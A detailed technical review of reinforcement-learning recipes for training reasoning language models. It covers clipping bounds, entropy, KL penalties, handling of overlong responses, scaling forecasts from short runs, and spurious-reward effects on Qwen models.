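The result for the DAPO loss comes from the unstable baseline. With an upper clipping bound of 0.26, that baseline stayed stable for about 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 3,500, so part of the higher asymptote may reflect the longer period of stable training. A good bound clearly matters in a fragile recipe, but nobody has shown that it raises the asymptote of a stable recipe such as ScaleRL, where even the choice of loss made little difference.

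CISPO may also appear insensitive to its cap because the tested values of 4, 5 and 8 are so loose. Few tokens quadruple in probability within eight small updates, so these caps probably affect almost none of them. A cap of 1.28 would have tested whether CISPO is robust because of the shape of its loss or only because of the loose caps. Either way, a setting that needs no tuning is useful to practitioners. GSPO is robust only in a weaker sense, because its clipping threshold first had to be searched for over orders of magnitude.

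Liu, Liu and colleagues compared upper clipping bounds of 0.20 and 0.28 on their Qwen3 models. The higher bound slowed the fall in entropy and improved test accuracy on the instruction-tuned models, but it hardly changed entropy on the pretrained-only models and sometimes lowered their accuracy. They note that clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in the pretrained-only models, so raising the bound could have little effect. This explains why accuracy didn't improve, but not why it sometimes fell. The drop could be chance, since only one seed is listed. Their configuration also makes only one pass over each batch, which keeps probability ratios close to 1, so the same change could matter more in a recipe like DAPO's.

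With an upper clipping bound of 0.20, clipping mainly affected connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often open a new line of reasoning. At 0.28, clipping was rarer and mostly affected function words such as "is" and "the". This suggests how a higher bound could keep reasoning varied, although the study did not measure whether it did.

In a further test on the instruction-tuned models, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving as the bound rose to 0.32, the highest value tested, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 0.28. Liu, Liu and colleagues call the smaller model's pattern an apparent "scaling law", which is too strong. Its optimum may be above 0.32, and these models gained too little from training to rank the bounds firmly. The larger model's result is close to the 0.26 that Khatri and colleagues chose for another 8-billion-parameter model that could already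 reason. A bound between 0.26 and 0.28 is a sensible starting point for such a model with the DAPO loss.

*Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) limits updates with a KL penalty, capped for each token, instead of clipping. It reports higher accuracy than its clipped baseline. A moderately higher cap also worked well.

### Entropy

Where the model chooses among next tokens a with probabilities π(a), the entropy is

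$$H=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

It is zero when the model is certain. RL usually lowers it, and many recipes treat a rapid fall, or entropy collapse, as a failure to prevent. For an update without clipping, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give an approximation from earlier work:

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(o\mid q),\,\hat A\big)$$

Entropy falls when the correct responses tend to be the ones to which the model already assigned high probability. This is usually the case for a competent model, so falling entropy may simply accompany learning.

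To isolate the effect of clipping, Chen and colleagues replaced the reward with a coin flip, which makes this covariance zero on average. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a clipping limit of 0.2 and no KL penalty. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, although clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Their theory predicts that whether entropy rises or falls without clipping depends on how unevenly the model spreads probability across its options. With only two options, random rewards lower entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824, and raise it otherwise.

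The experiment shows that clipping pushes entropy down, but not how much this matters in normal training. With random rewards, the covariance that mainly drives entropy averages out, so a small asymmetry from clipping can determine whether entropy rises or falls. That covariance could easily outweigh the effect of clipping when the rewards are real.

Entropy was also a poor guide to accuracy in these runs, since random rewards improved accuracy both when entropy rose and when it fell. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and accuracy dropped sharply. In this setting, clipping guarded against oversized updates but wasn't needed for the early gains.

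Khatri and colleagues saw a similar disconnect with real rewards when they trained ScaleRL with batches of 768 and 2,048 responses. Entropy followed nearly the same path from step to step, yet the larger batch did much better on downstream tests throughout and had a fitted asymptote of 0.645 instead of 0.610. Entropy alone therefore can't predict performance. At equal compute, however, the run with the larger batch would have had higher entropy, because it takes fewer steps and entropy falls with each step. The runs also differed in batch size, so comparing them can't show the effect of raising entropy alone.

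In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) raised entropy directly by adding an entropy bonus to PPO's loss. Lian trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters for 520 steps on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The bonus increased both the share of clipped tokens and the distance from the reference model, and it lowered accuracy. The extra exploration might have helped in a longer run, but the result is a reason not to treat higher entropy as a goal in itself.

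### What a KL penalty restrains

The standard penalised objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)}\Big]$$

If the model could set the probability of every response independently, the best solution would be

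$$\pi^*(o\mid q)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)\,e^{R(o)/\beta},\qquad p^*=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e^{-1/\beta}}$$

where p is the reference model's success rate with rewards of 0 and 1, and p* is the success rate at the optimum. A model that starts at 20% would stop at 40% with β = 1, but could exceed 99.9% with β = 0.1. In this idealised case, the small values in common use barely lower the ceiling.

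Real training also changes the style of whole responses, and the KL penalty applies to those changes too. Suppose the divergence averages 0.01 per token over a response of 5,000 tokens. The total divergence is then 50, so the penalty is 0.05 with β = 0.001 and 2 with β = 0.04, which is twice the reward for a right answer. Because the total grows with response length, a β that gives a negligible penalty on short answers can give a severe one on long answers.

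Even a tiny KL penalty can affect how varied a model's correct responses are. Under the formula for the optimal policy with this penalty, correct responses keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* contrasts this with training without a penalty, where the model collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

When every response to a prompt is right, the advantages are zero, but the KL penalty still pulls the model towards the reference. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) found that removing the easiest questions lowered accuracy, and attributes this to the loss of that pull. ScaleRL drops every prompt whose responses are all right, which might do more harm in a recipe with a KL penalty.

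### Implementing the penalty

Software estimates the divergence from sampled tokens, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the details can change what the model learns. They compared the plain log-ratio with GRPO's estimate, x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. They put each either in the reward or directly in the loss:

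| Estimate | Place | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| x − log x − 1 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| x − log x − 1 | Loss, as in GRPO | Biased | Stable |

The expected gradient is zero because the software differentiates the log-ratio but not the sampling that produced the tokens. This leaves only the gradient of the token's log-probability, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline's contribution to the policy gradient does. An ablation that adds the log-ratio to the loss therefore compares training without a penalty to the same training with added gradient noise.

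Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with fresh responses for every update. Putting the KL penalty in the reward as a log-ratio worked better than GRPO's version of the penalty. With β at 0.05, the average relative gain for Qwen was 6% on maths tests and 19% on college science questions, while for Llama it was 16% and 4%. For both stable versions, a smaller β gave higher accuracy. But the tested values ranged from 0.05 to 1, so this is evidence against strong penalties and only weak evidence about the 0.001 that many recipes use.

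### Convention and controlled tests

Most of the recipes in the large sweeps have no KL penalty, but few of their developers tested that choice. Khatri and colleagues followed Magistral and MiniMax in omitting it. Liu, Liu and colleagues set the coefficient to zero and did not vary it. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) sets it to zero "for simplicity" and cites three earlier papers that did the same. The success of these recipes shows that the penalty is dispensable in those settings, but they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

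Controlled comparisons exist, mostly at small scale. *The Synergy Dilemma* trained a model that takes images and text. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varied the penalty on low-entropy tokens, those that the model was already fairly sure of. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) and *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared a weak penalty with a strong one. These are their scores:

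| Study | Test | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* | Average of five benchmarks | 0 / 0.005 | 52.9 / 55.1 |
| *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0 / 0.001 / 0.005 | 26.6 / 29.4 / 26.2 |
| *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery* | Average of four measures | 0.001 / 0.04 | 52.7 / 51.5 |
| *Rethinking RL Evaluation* | GSM8K | 0.001 / 0.05 | 90.6 / 91.2 |
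| *Rethinking RL Evaluation* | MATH | 0.001 / 0.05 | 73.7 / 73.7 |

Differences of one to three points could come from retraining with another seed, so the table can't establish a precise best value of β. Extreme values of β have larger effects. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a β of 0.001 preserved accuracy, while 0.1 lowered it by more than five points compared with GRPO. Lian got the best accuracy with β at 0.0075 and 0.01, and clearly worse results at 0.04.

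The evidence for a KL penalty comes mainly from runs that went wrong without one. In *The Synergy Dilemma*, the training reward collapsed after step 300 when the penalty's coefficient, β, was zero. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trained agents to operate graphical interfaces, found that without a penalty, test results worsened while the training reward kept rising. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a β of 0.04 delayed collapse in GRPO but reduced accuracy considerably.

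*ThinkPrior* (2026) compares training with and without a KL penalty over repeated runs, which is rare. Within 300 steps, its baseline method lost more than 10 points from its peak on MATH-500 in four of six runs without the penalty and in two of four runs with β at 0.04 (p = 1.00). Ten runs are far too few to rule out a useful effect, and *ThinkPrior* set the 10-point criterion after inspecting the curves. The runs do show that a fairly strong penalty does not always prevent collapse.

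### Resetting the reference

ProRL kept its KL penalty through about 2,000 steps and reset the reference model to the current model along the way. Each reset returns the penalty to zero, and the penalty then depends only on how far the model has moved since. Resets therefore let the model move further in total than a fixed reference would, and the penalty mainly limits how fast it moves. ProRL also used entropy controls and other techniques, so its success doesn't show that the penalty was necessary.

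Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested resetting the KL reference model in *ARMOR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its AIME 2024 score, averaged over 32 answers, was about to decline. They then continued training from that peak, with the peak model as the reference. Without a KL penalty, the score fell at once. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved briefly and then fell, and with β at 1 it stayed flat. When they used the original pretrained model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

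Huang, Wu and colleagues blame the direction of the divergence. Their objective penalises a model for giving responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but not for losing responses that the reference would give, so the model can narrow to a few patterns with little penalty. This explanation is doubtful for their main runs, which put GRPO's estimate of the divergence in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that when responses are sampled from the current model, the gradient of this estimate is that of the opposite divergence at each token, which does penalise losing those responses. Huang, Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with an estimate that has the intended gradient, so the direction probably isn't the main problem. Their remedy adds a correct response from the reference model to every group and optimises a mixture of the two models. Models trained this way kept improving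 where the penalty had failed.

A KL penalty is more clearly useful when responses are stale. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, with the generator up to 5, 10 or 20 updates behind the trainer. The two sound versions of the penalty stabilised otherwise unstable training, with β at only 0.005. ScaleRL allows a lag of eight updates without a penalty, so CISPO and the 32-bit final layer may provide some of the same stability.

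### Responses that run too long

A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer normally counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. Recipes handle this in three main ways:

- Masking, or overlong filtering, leaves the unfinished response out of the loss.
- A length penalty lowers the reward as a response approaches the limit.
- An interruption makes the model stop reasoning and answer, so the response earns a real reward.

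For a response of T tokens, the length penalty that Khatri and colleagues took from DAPO is

$$R_{\mathrm{length}}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{L_{\max}-T}{L_{\mathrm{cache}}}-1,\ -1,\ 0\Big)$$

They set L_max to 14,000 tokens and L_cache to 2,000, and applied the penalty only to correct responses. A correct response therefore earned the full reward of 1 up to 12,000 tokens, 0.5 at 13,000 and 0 at 14,000. The penalty did no better than interruptions in ScaleRL and lowered JustRL's accuracy. Interruptions therefore look safer, but no study has compared the two in a recipe like JustRL.

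Khatri and colleagues advise monitoring the share of truncated responses, because runs with many of them tended to break down. With batches of 2,048, the share occasionally approached 7%, but training remained stable because enough complete responses were left. On the larger Scout model it stayed below 2%, perhaps because larger models follow the interruption better. These are correlations, and a model that is already deteriorating may produce longer responses, so instability could cause truncation as well as result from it.

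Liu, Liu and colleagues tested masking truncated responses on both versions of Qwen3-8B at different length limits. At 8,000 tokens, masking helped substantially and led to shorter responses. At 20,000 tokens, most of the benefit disappeared, and responses became longer than without masking. This is probably because the 8,000-token limit stops many responses in the middle of useful reasoning, and penalizing them gives the model a misleading training signal. Responses that reach 20,000 tokens are more often stuck in repetition, so masking them mostly discards text the model could learn little from.

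They also report that on the instruction-tuned model, masking reduced the share of truncated responses that were endlessly repetitive, and suggest that the model learned better when to stop. That share can also fall because more responses reach the length limit while still reasoning, so the number of repetitive responses would have been better evidence. Their recommendations are also hard to reconcile, because Lite PPO leaves masking out even though masking had helped at about 8,000 tokens, their standard limit. They credit leaving it out for part of Lite PPO's lead on the 8-billion-parameter model.

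### Final performance or stability

Preventing a collapse is easy to confuse with improving final performance, because a regulariser that prevents a collapse at step 300 greatly improves the score at step 500. It has improved final performance only if the longer run beats the best checkpoint from before the collapse, and last-step scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

Of these settings, the length limit has the strongest evidence of an effect on final performance. When Khatri and colleagues raised ScaleRL's limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the asymptote rose from 0.610 to 0.645. Both runs were stable, so preventing a collapse can't explain the gain, although only one run used the longer limit. A strong KL penalty with a fixed reference can lower final performance. The upper clipping bound probably also affects it when the recipe is fragile and uses DAPO's loss.

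The evidence for the other choices concerns stability. A weak KL penalty can stabilize runs that train on stale responses, and masking or interruptions keep truncated responses from distorting training. The exact value of CISPO's cap made no measurable difference. No experiment here shows that raising entropy improves a run that is already stable, and Lian's entropy bonus made one such run worse.

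The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a KL ablation in a recipe that is already stable at scale. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 to ScaleRL, once with a fixed reference and once with resets, would take two runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. If both matched the existing asymptote, there would be experimental support for the convention of omitting the penalty.

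## Whether short runs and small models predict large ones

Nearly all ablations use a fraction of the compute of the training runs they are meant to inform. Khatri and colleagues used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours for each baseline ablation and 100,000 for their longest run. Liu, Liu and colleagues' configuration allows about half a million training responses, while JustRL's longer run used nine million. If the ranking of recipes changes between those scales, a sweep's conclusions can be correct at its own scale and wrong at the larger one. Extra seeds don't protect against this, because they only repeat the comparison at the smaller scale.

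Scaling up can mean training the same model for longer or training a larger model. The evidence about longer training is much better.

### A crossover in ScaleRL's runs

Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL with batches of 768 and 2,048 responses. The smaller batch has a fitted asymptote of 0.610, a B of 1.92 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours. For the larger batch, the values are 0.645, 1.70 and 10,909. If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.30, the fitted curves give these pass rates:

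| GPU-hours | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 768 | 0.519 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.608 | 0.610 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.353 | 0.428 | 0.527 | 0.611 | 0.637 |

The curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours. The starting rate is an assumption, but other plausible values give similar results. The curves would cross at about 45,000 GPU-hours if the starting rate were 0.20, and at about 30,000 if it were 0.40.

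A comparison that stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours, like the baseline ablations, would have put the smaller batch 17 points ahead, eight times the error margin of 0.02. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the length of the leave-one-out runs, it would still have been 7 points ahead. Researchers would have confidently rejected the larger batch on those scores, but a 100,000 GPU-hour run with the smaller batch would have produced a worse model. The smaller batch is the better choice for a team with only 16,000 GPU-hours, so advice about batch size should specify the compute budget it applies to.

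The crossing point is uncertain. If the larger batch's asymptote were off by 0.02 in either direction and nothing else changed, the curves would cross between 29,000 and 63,000 GPU-hours. A batch of 512 had an asymptote of 0.605, about the same as that of a batch of 768, so the evidence that bigger batches raise the asymptote comes from the single run with a batch of 2,048.

The limit on response length follows the same pattern. Raising it from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens moves the midpoint of the fitted curve from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours, and the two curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours.

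The outcome of a short comparison also depends on which problems are used for evaluation. The larger batch led on downstream benchmarks throughout, even while it was behind on held-out training problems. Runs with smaller batches stopped improving early on the benchmarks, although their held-out pass rate was still rising. Someone who judged a short run by competition benchmarks might therefore have picked the larger batch, which wins in the long run. This is only one example, and small benchmarks are noisy, so it isn't a general reason to prefer benchmarks to held-out problems.

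### How much of the curve a forecast needs

Curve fitting should help here, because a higher fitted asymptote could identify the better recipe before the curves cross. But this works only if the run has gone far enough. When C is far below C_mid, the sigmoid is approximately

$$R_C\approx R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}^{B}}\,C^{B}$$

Early measurements therefore determine only the ratio (A − R₀)/C_mid^B. Doubling the eventual gain and multiplying C_mid by 2^(1/B) would leave this part of the curve unchanged.

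The fitted curve for the larger batch has made only 37% of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours. Another curve, with an asymptote of 0.80, a B of 1.54 and a midpoint of 16,000 GPU-hours, stays within 0.002 of it from 1,500 to 8,000 GPU-hours. Sampling noise on each measurement can be twice that difference, so no fit could reliably tell the two curves apart, yet they differ by 0.13 at 100,000 GPU-hours. The smaller batch is much easier to forecast because its curve has made 90% of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours.

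Options that start slowly are therefore the hardest to forecast and the most likely to overtake others later. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run with the larger batch. According to the calculation above, the larger batch had already overtaken the smaller one by then.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* ran into this problem with chess models trained on human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally with RL on puzzles. The RL runs started from checkpoints of models with 20 to 680 million parameters and lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps. Only the runs on the smallest model went far enough to determine a sigmoid fit. For the rest, the paper fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and that line has no ceiling.

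Across the chess models, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text (here, chess moves), was a good predictor of accuracy after a given amount of RL. The absolute rank correlation was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations of RL compute and 0.99 at 10²⁰. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on maths when RL started from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. But every RL run on the chess models used GRPO, so the relationship can help predict how good a model will become, but not which recipe will suit it best.

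### Outside tests of the sigmoid

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, from October 2026, tests forecasts on a pretrained-only Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. One run used 48,000 maths problems, and a second used the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. The paper fits both the sigmoid and a log-linear law,

$$R_C=R_0+B_{\mathrm{lin}}\log(C/C_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute. Over the first 200 steps, both formulas fitted almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99.

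The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The mixed run levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted, on two maths benchmarks, a planning benchmark and the average score. The two runs shared about 90% of their training problems, and nothing in the first 200 steps showed which formula would fit each run. There was only one run of each kind, so chance may also explain the difference.

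Forecasts were generally reliable for maths benchmarks but less reliable for coding and planning, and individual benchmarks varied more than their average. This test was harder than Khatri and colleagues' because most of the benchmarks differ from the training problems.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason why both formulas fit well. In a simplified model, where training mainly makes valid solution strategies more likely, each formula is a local approximation to the learning curve. The error stays below 1% if the probability of choosing a valid strategy changes by no more than 0.3 over the fitted range, and the bound on the error grows with the square of that change. A close fit over a short range is therefore weak evidence that a run will level off, and even weaker evidence of the level at which it will do so.

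These forecasts also extrapolate much less far than a sweep requires. Khatri and colleagues checked theirs at two to three times the compute used for fitting, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* checked its own at just under twice. Going from a 4,000-hour ablation to a 100,000-hour run means extrapolating by a factor of 25.

### Fitting unstable runs

In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) had to fit curves to noisier data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions, started RL from 32 different checkpoints and estimated a ceiling for each. They first discarded points unusually far from the curve, and in some fits they then used only the 75% or 85% of points closest to it. If a run didn't follow a sigmoid at all, they took its peak score as the ceiling. This is a sensible fallback, but it means comparing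 a score that one run reached with a projected score for another.

On average, the fits used the first 71% of the data points and predicted the rest to within about 0.9 points. The fitted ceilings were much less stable. With the dataset of hard problems, three successive checkpoints had ceilings of 77.8, 82.8 and 80.3, although their scores before RL were 74.7, 76.2 and 76.9. The fitted B ranged from 0.3 to 11.2. At a B of 0.3, a run reaches 90% of its gain only after about 1,500 times its midpoint compute, so the ceiling is almost no use for predicting the result of a run of practical size. The cut-off for discarding data points also varied between fits, which gives the analyst some influence over the result.

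A large difference that appears in many fits is more convincing. All five ceilings after supervised training on 1,000 examples were between 75.9 and 77.0, and all twelve after training on 889,000 examples were between 80.1 and 84.0. The advantage of hard problems over a random mixture depends much more on the single checkpoint at 82.8.

### Predicting the best settings

The best test over a larger range of compute comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They tried 49 combinations of learning rate and batch size on four model sizes at each of seven compute budgets, with repeated seeds. They fitted the trend in the best settings up to 10¹⁶ operations and used it to choose settings for 10¹⁷. The predicted settings scored 32.0 on Starpilot and 63.5 on Craftax,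 compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best combinations. They later used their trends to configure a Craftax run with 10¹⁹ operations, which set a record for the game.

The best batch size grew as compute to the power of 0.39 in Starpilot and 0.26 in Craftax. With ten times the compute, the best batch is about 2.5 times as large in Starpilot and 1.8 times as large in Craftax, so a batch size tuned in a small run will be too small for a large one. This agrees with the crossover in ScaleRL. Zheng and colleagues succeeded because they extrapolated the trend across budgets instead of reusing the best setting from the smallest budget. A language-model sweep could do the same by testing fewer options, each at three or four budgets.

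They could not extrapolate the average game score well, so they instead forecast a rating based on which agent scored higher on the same levels. In Craftax, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they excluded the smallest compute budget when fitting that game's settings. They link this irregularity to a known problem in which an agent's progress on one skill hinders its learning of others, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in every RL environment. A language model trained on several subjects at once might have a similar problem.

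### Rankings from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Li (March 2026) tested the effect of model size directly, using instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The study has about 240 training runs, of which about 55 belong to the comparison across sizes. These are the scores on GSM8K, in per cent:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised training | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
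| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller sizes but first at 7 billion parameters. Supervised training falls from second at 1.5 billion to last at 7 billion. Li calls this a complete inversion caused by scale and advises validating methods at the intended deployment size.

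The advice is good, but the reversal has little to do with RL recipes. Li did not run GRPO above 1.5 billion parameters because each RL run needs two processors, so the reversal involves only supervised training and methods that learn from preference pairs. GRPO did rise from fifth of six methods at 0.5 billion parameters to first at 1.5 billion. But Li gave the 1.5-billion-parameter models eight worked examples in the prompt and the smallest models none, so the prompt changed along with the model size.

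Much of SimPO's victory also depends on how the program reads answers. The scores above require an exact answer format. Li also reports a flexible measure that looks for the answer in other formats, and at 7 billion parameters it gives a different order:

| Method | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| Supervised training | 76.4 | 80.3 |

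SimPO drops to fourth, and its lead over supervised training is smaller than the sampling error on 1,319 questions. Flexible matching can also make mistakes. If the program takes the last number in a response, as such programs often do, it will miss a correct answer when the model writes another number afterward. Under both measures, though, DPO was well behind supervised training at 1.5 billion parameters and well ahead at 7 billion. The supervised runs imitated the dataset's solutions, while the preference pairs came from the model's own attempts, so a stronger model may have had less to gain from imitation.

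Answer format also explains the strange dip at 3 billion parameters. Before training, that model scored 10.7% with strict matching but 62.9% with flexible matching. Supervised training, DPO and SimPO all lowered the flexible score, to between 40.6% and 44.3%. The 3B column therefore mainly measures how often each model used the required format.

The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the whole model. To check whether LoRA caused the inversion, Li compared it with full training at 3 billion parameters and found almost no difference. But SimPO scored exactly 6.90% both ways, and supervised training with LoRA scored 18.04%, the same as Li's original run with full training. Different training methods seldom produce identical scores on 1,319 questions, so someone should confirm that the LoRA setting took effect. Even if it did, the check would be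 little evidence about LoRA at 7 billion parameters, because most of the failures at 3 billion concern format.

CISPO, ScaleRL's loss function, collapsed in Li's runs at both 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (5.2% at the larger size). The most likely cause is a fault in the implementation or settings, which a larger model would not have fixed, so the result shouldn't count as evidence about model size. Li's version limits the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, a far tighter range than ScaleRL's. Li also reports that 73% to 85% of ratios hit these limits, compared with about 0.3% of tokens in Liu, Liu and colleagues' pretrained-only models, and that the measured KL divergence was not a valid number.

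### A larger model under the same recipe

ScaleRL's run on Llama 4 Scout is evidence that an RL recipe developed on a small model can work on a much larger one. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of the run, and it predicted performance accurately up to 45,000. The curve's asymptote was 0.710, and Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute that model used.

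The forecast used Scout's own early training, so it doesn't show that the smaller model's curve could have predicted Scout's. A successful run also doesn't show that every component was still the best choice. Stability problems seem more serious on Scout, where the 32-bit final layer mattered more than on the smaller model and collapsed GSPO runs did not recover after restarts.

The reason may be Scout's mixture-of-experts design rather than its size. In such a model, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to different parameters, which could increase the mismatch between generator and trainer.

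### Which conclusions carry over

Runs that had nearly levelled off give the safest conclusions about longer training of the same model. ScaleRL had made 97% of its gain by 16,000 GPU-hours, so leave-one-out variants that performed about equally by then had little room to diverge later.

A recipe that fails after 3,500 GPU-hours is a poor candidate for a longer run, but one that is still stable at that point may fail later, as the DeepSeek version did after 6,000. Slow damage is also easy to miss in short runs. In JustRL, results with a length penalty began to differ from those of the plain recipe only after about 2,000 steps, four times the length of Liu, Liu and colleagues' runs. The normalisation and averaging rules they prefer may still be better in longer training, but their experiments can't establish that.

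Rankings of batch sizes and length limits from short runs need to be retested in longer ones, because a setting that slows early learning can reach a higher asymptote. Short runs are still useful for ruling out values that make training collapse.

The evidence that rankings hold across model sizes is weaker. No study here repeats a broad set of RL ablations on two models of very different size. Even a small difference in size can matter. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' tests, the best upper clipping bound was at least 0.32 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.28 for the one with 8 billion. If a component that protects against instability makes no difference on a small model, that is a particularly weak reason to remove it from a large one.

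Conclusions that follow from the algebra of the loss are much safer to extend to larger models. For example, clipping has no effect at any model size if a recipe takes one gradient step per batch and its generator and trainer compute the same token probabilities. Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards magnifies small length penalties when every answer in the group is correct, whatever the model.

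## Whether results carry over to other base models and tasks

An ablation's result can also depend on the base model and the task. Most of the smaller experiments on recipes trained Qwen models and scored them on maths. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a strong reason to distrust that combination. Training with random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained-only model specialised in maths, by 21.4 points, while training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

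### Training on coin flips

Shao and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty for 300 steps and changed only the reward. The model started at 49.4%, and these were its gains:

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
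| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and incorrect rewards, and some got worse. The effect was much weaker on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was written after the model's release, correct rewards did clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

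On this model, only 7.7 points on MATH-500 separate a perfectly informative reward from a useless one. If one recipe beats another by 3 points in an ablation on this model alone, the score can't show whether it learned more from the reward or just amplified more strongly whatever the random rewards amplified. *Balanced Aggregation* and *ARMOR* both trained this model, so the problem affects part of the evidence on averaging rules and KL penalties.

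Random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1, but the two kinds of training may improve the score in different ways. With random rewards, the model wrote Python code in more and more of its answers. With correct rewards, code use rose at first and then fell as the model's plain-language answers improved. The gain from random rewards therefore doesn't show that 21.4 of the 29.1 points are spurious.

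The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends adding runs with spurious rewards as a control. Suppose recipe A scores 78% with correct rewards and 71% with random ones, while recipe B scores 77% and 60%. A scores higher, but switching from random to correct rewards adds 17 points for B and only 7 for A, so B is probably the better choice for a model without Qwen's tendencies. Random-reward runs can vary a lot between seeds, so each control would need several runs.

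### Amplified habits

Shao and colleagues attribute their results to RL amplifying useful habits from pretraining. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time. For answers without code, the paper gives 28%, 29% and 35% in different places, but only 28% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%. Training with random rewards eventually raised code use to 95.6%.

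More frequent use of code can explain only about half of the gain. If accuracy with code and accuracy without code had each stayed the same, using code 95.6% of the time would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as another useful habit that training can bring out.

They also made models start every answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. The same instruction helped one model and badly hurt others:

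| Model | Usual prompt | Made to use Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
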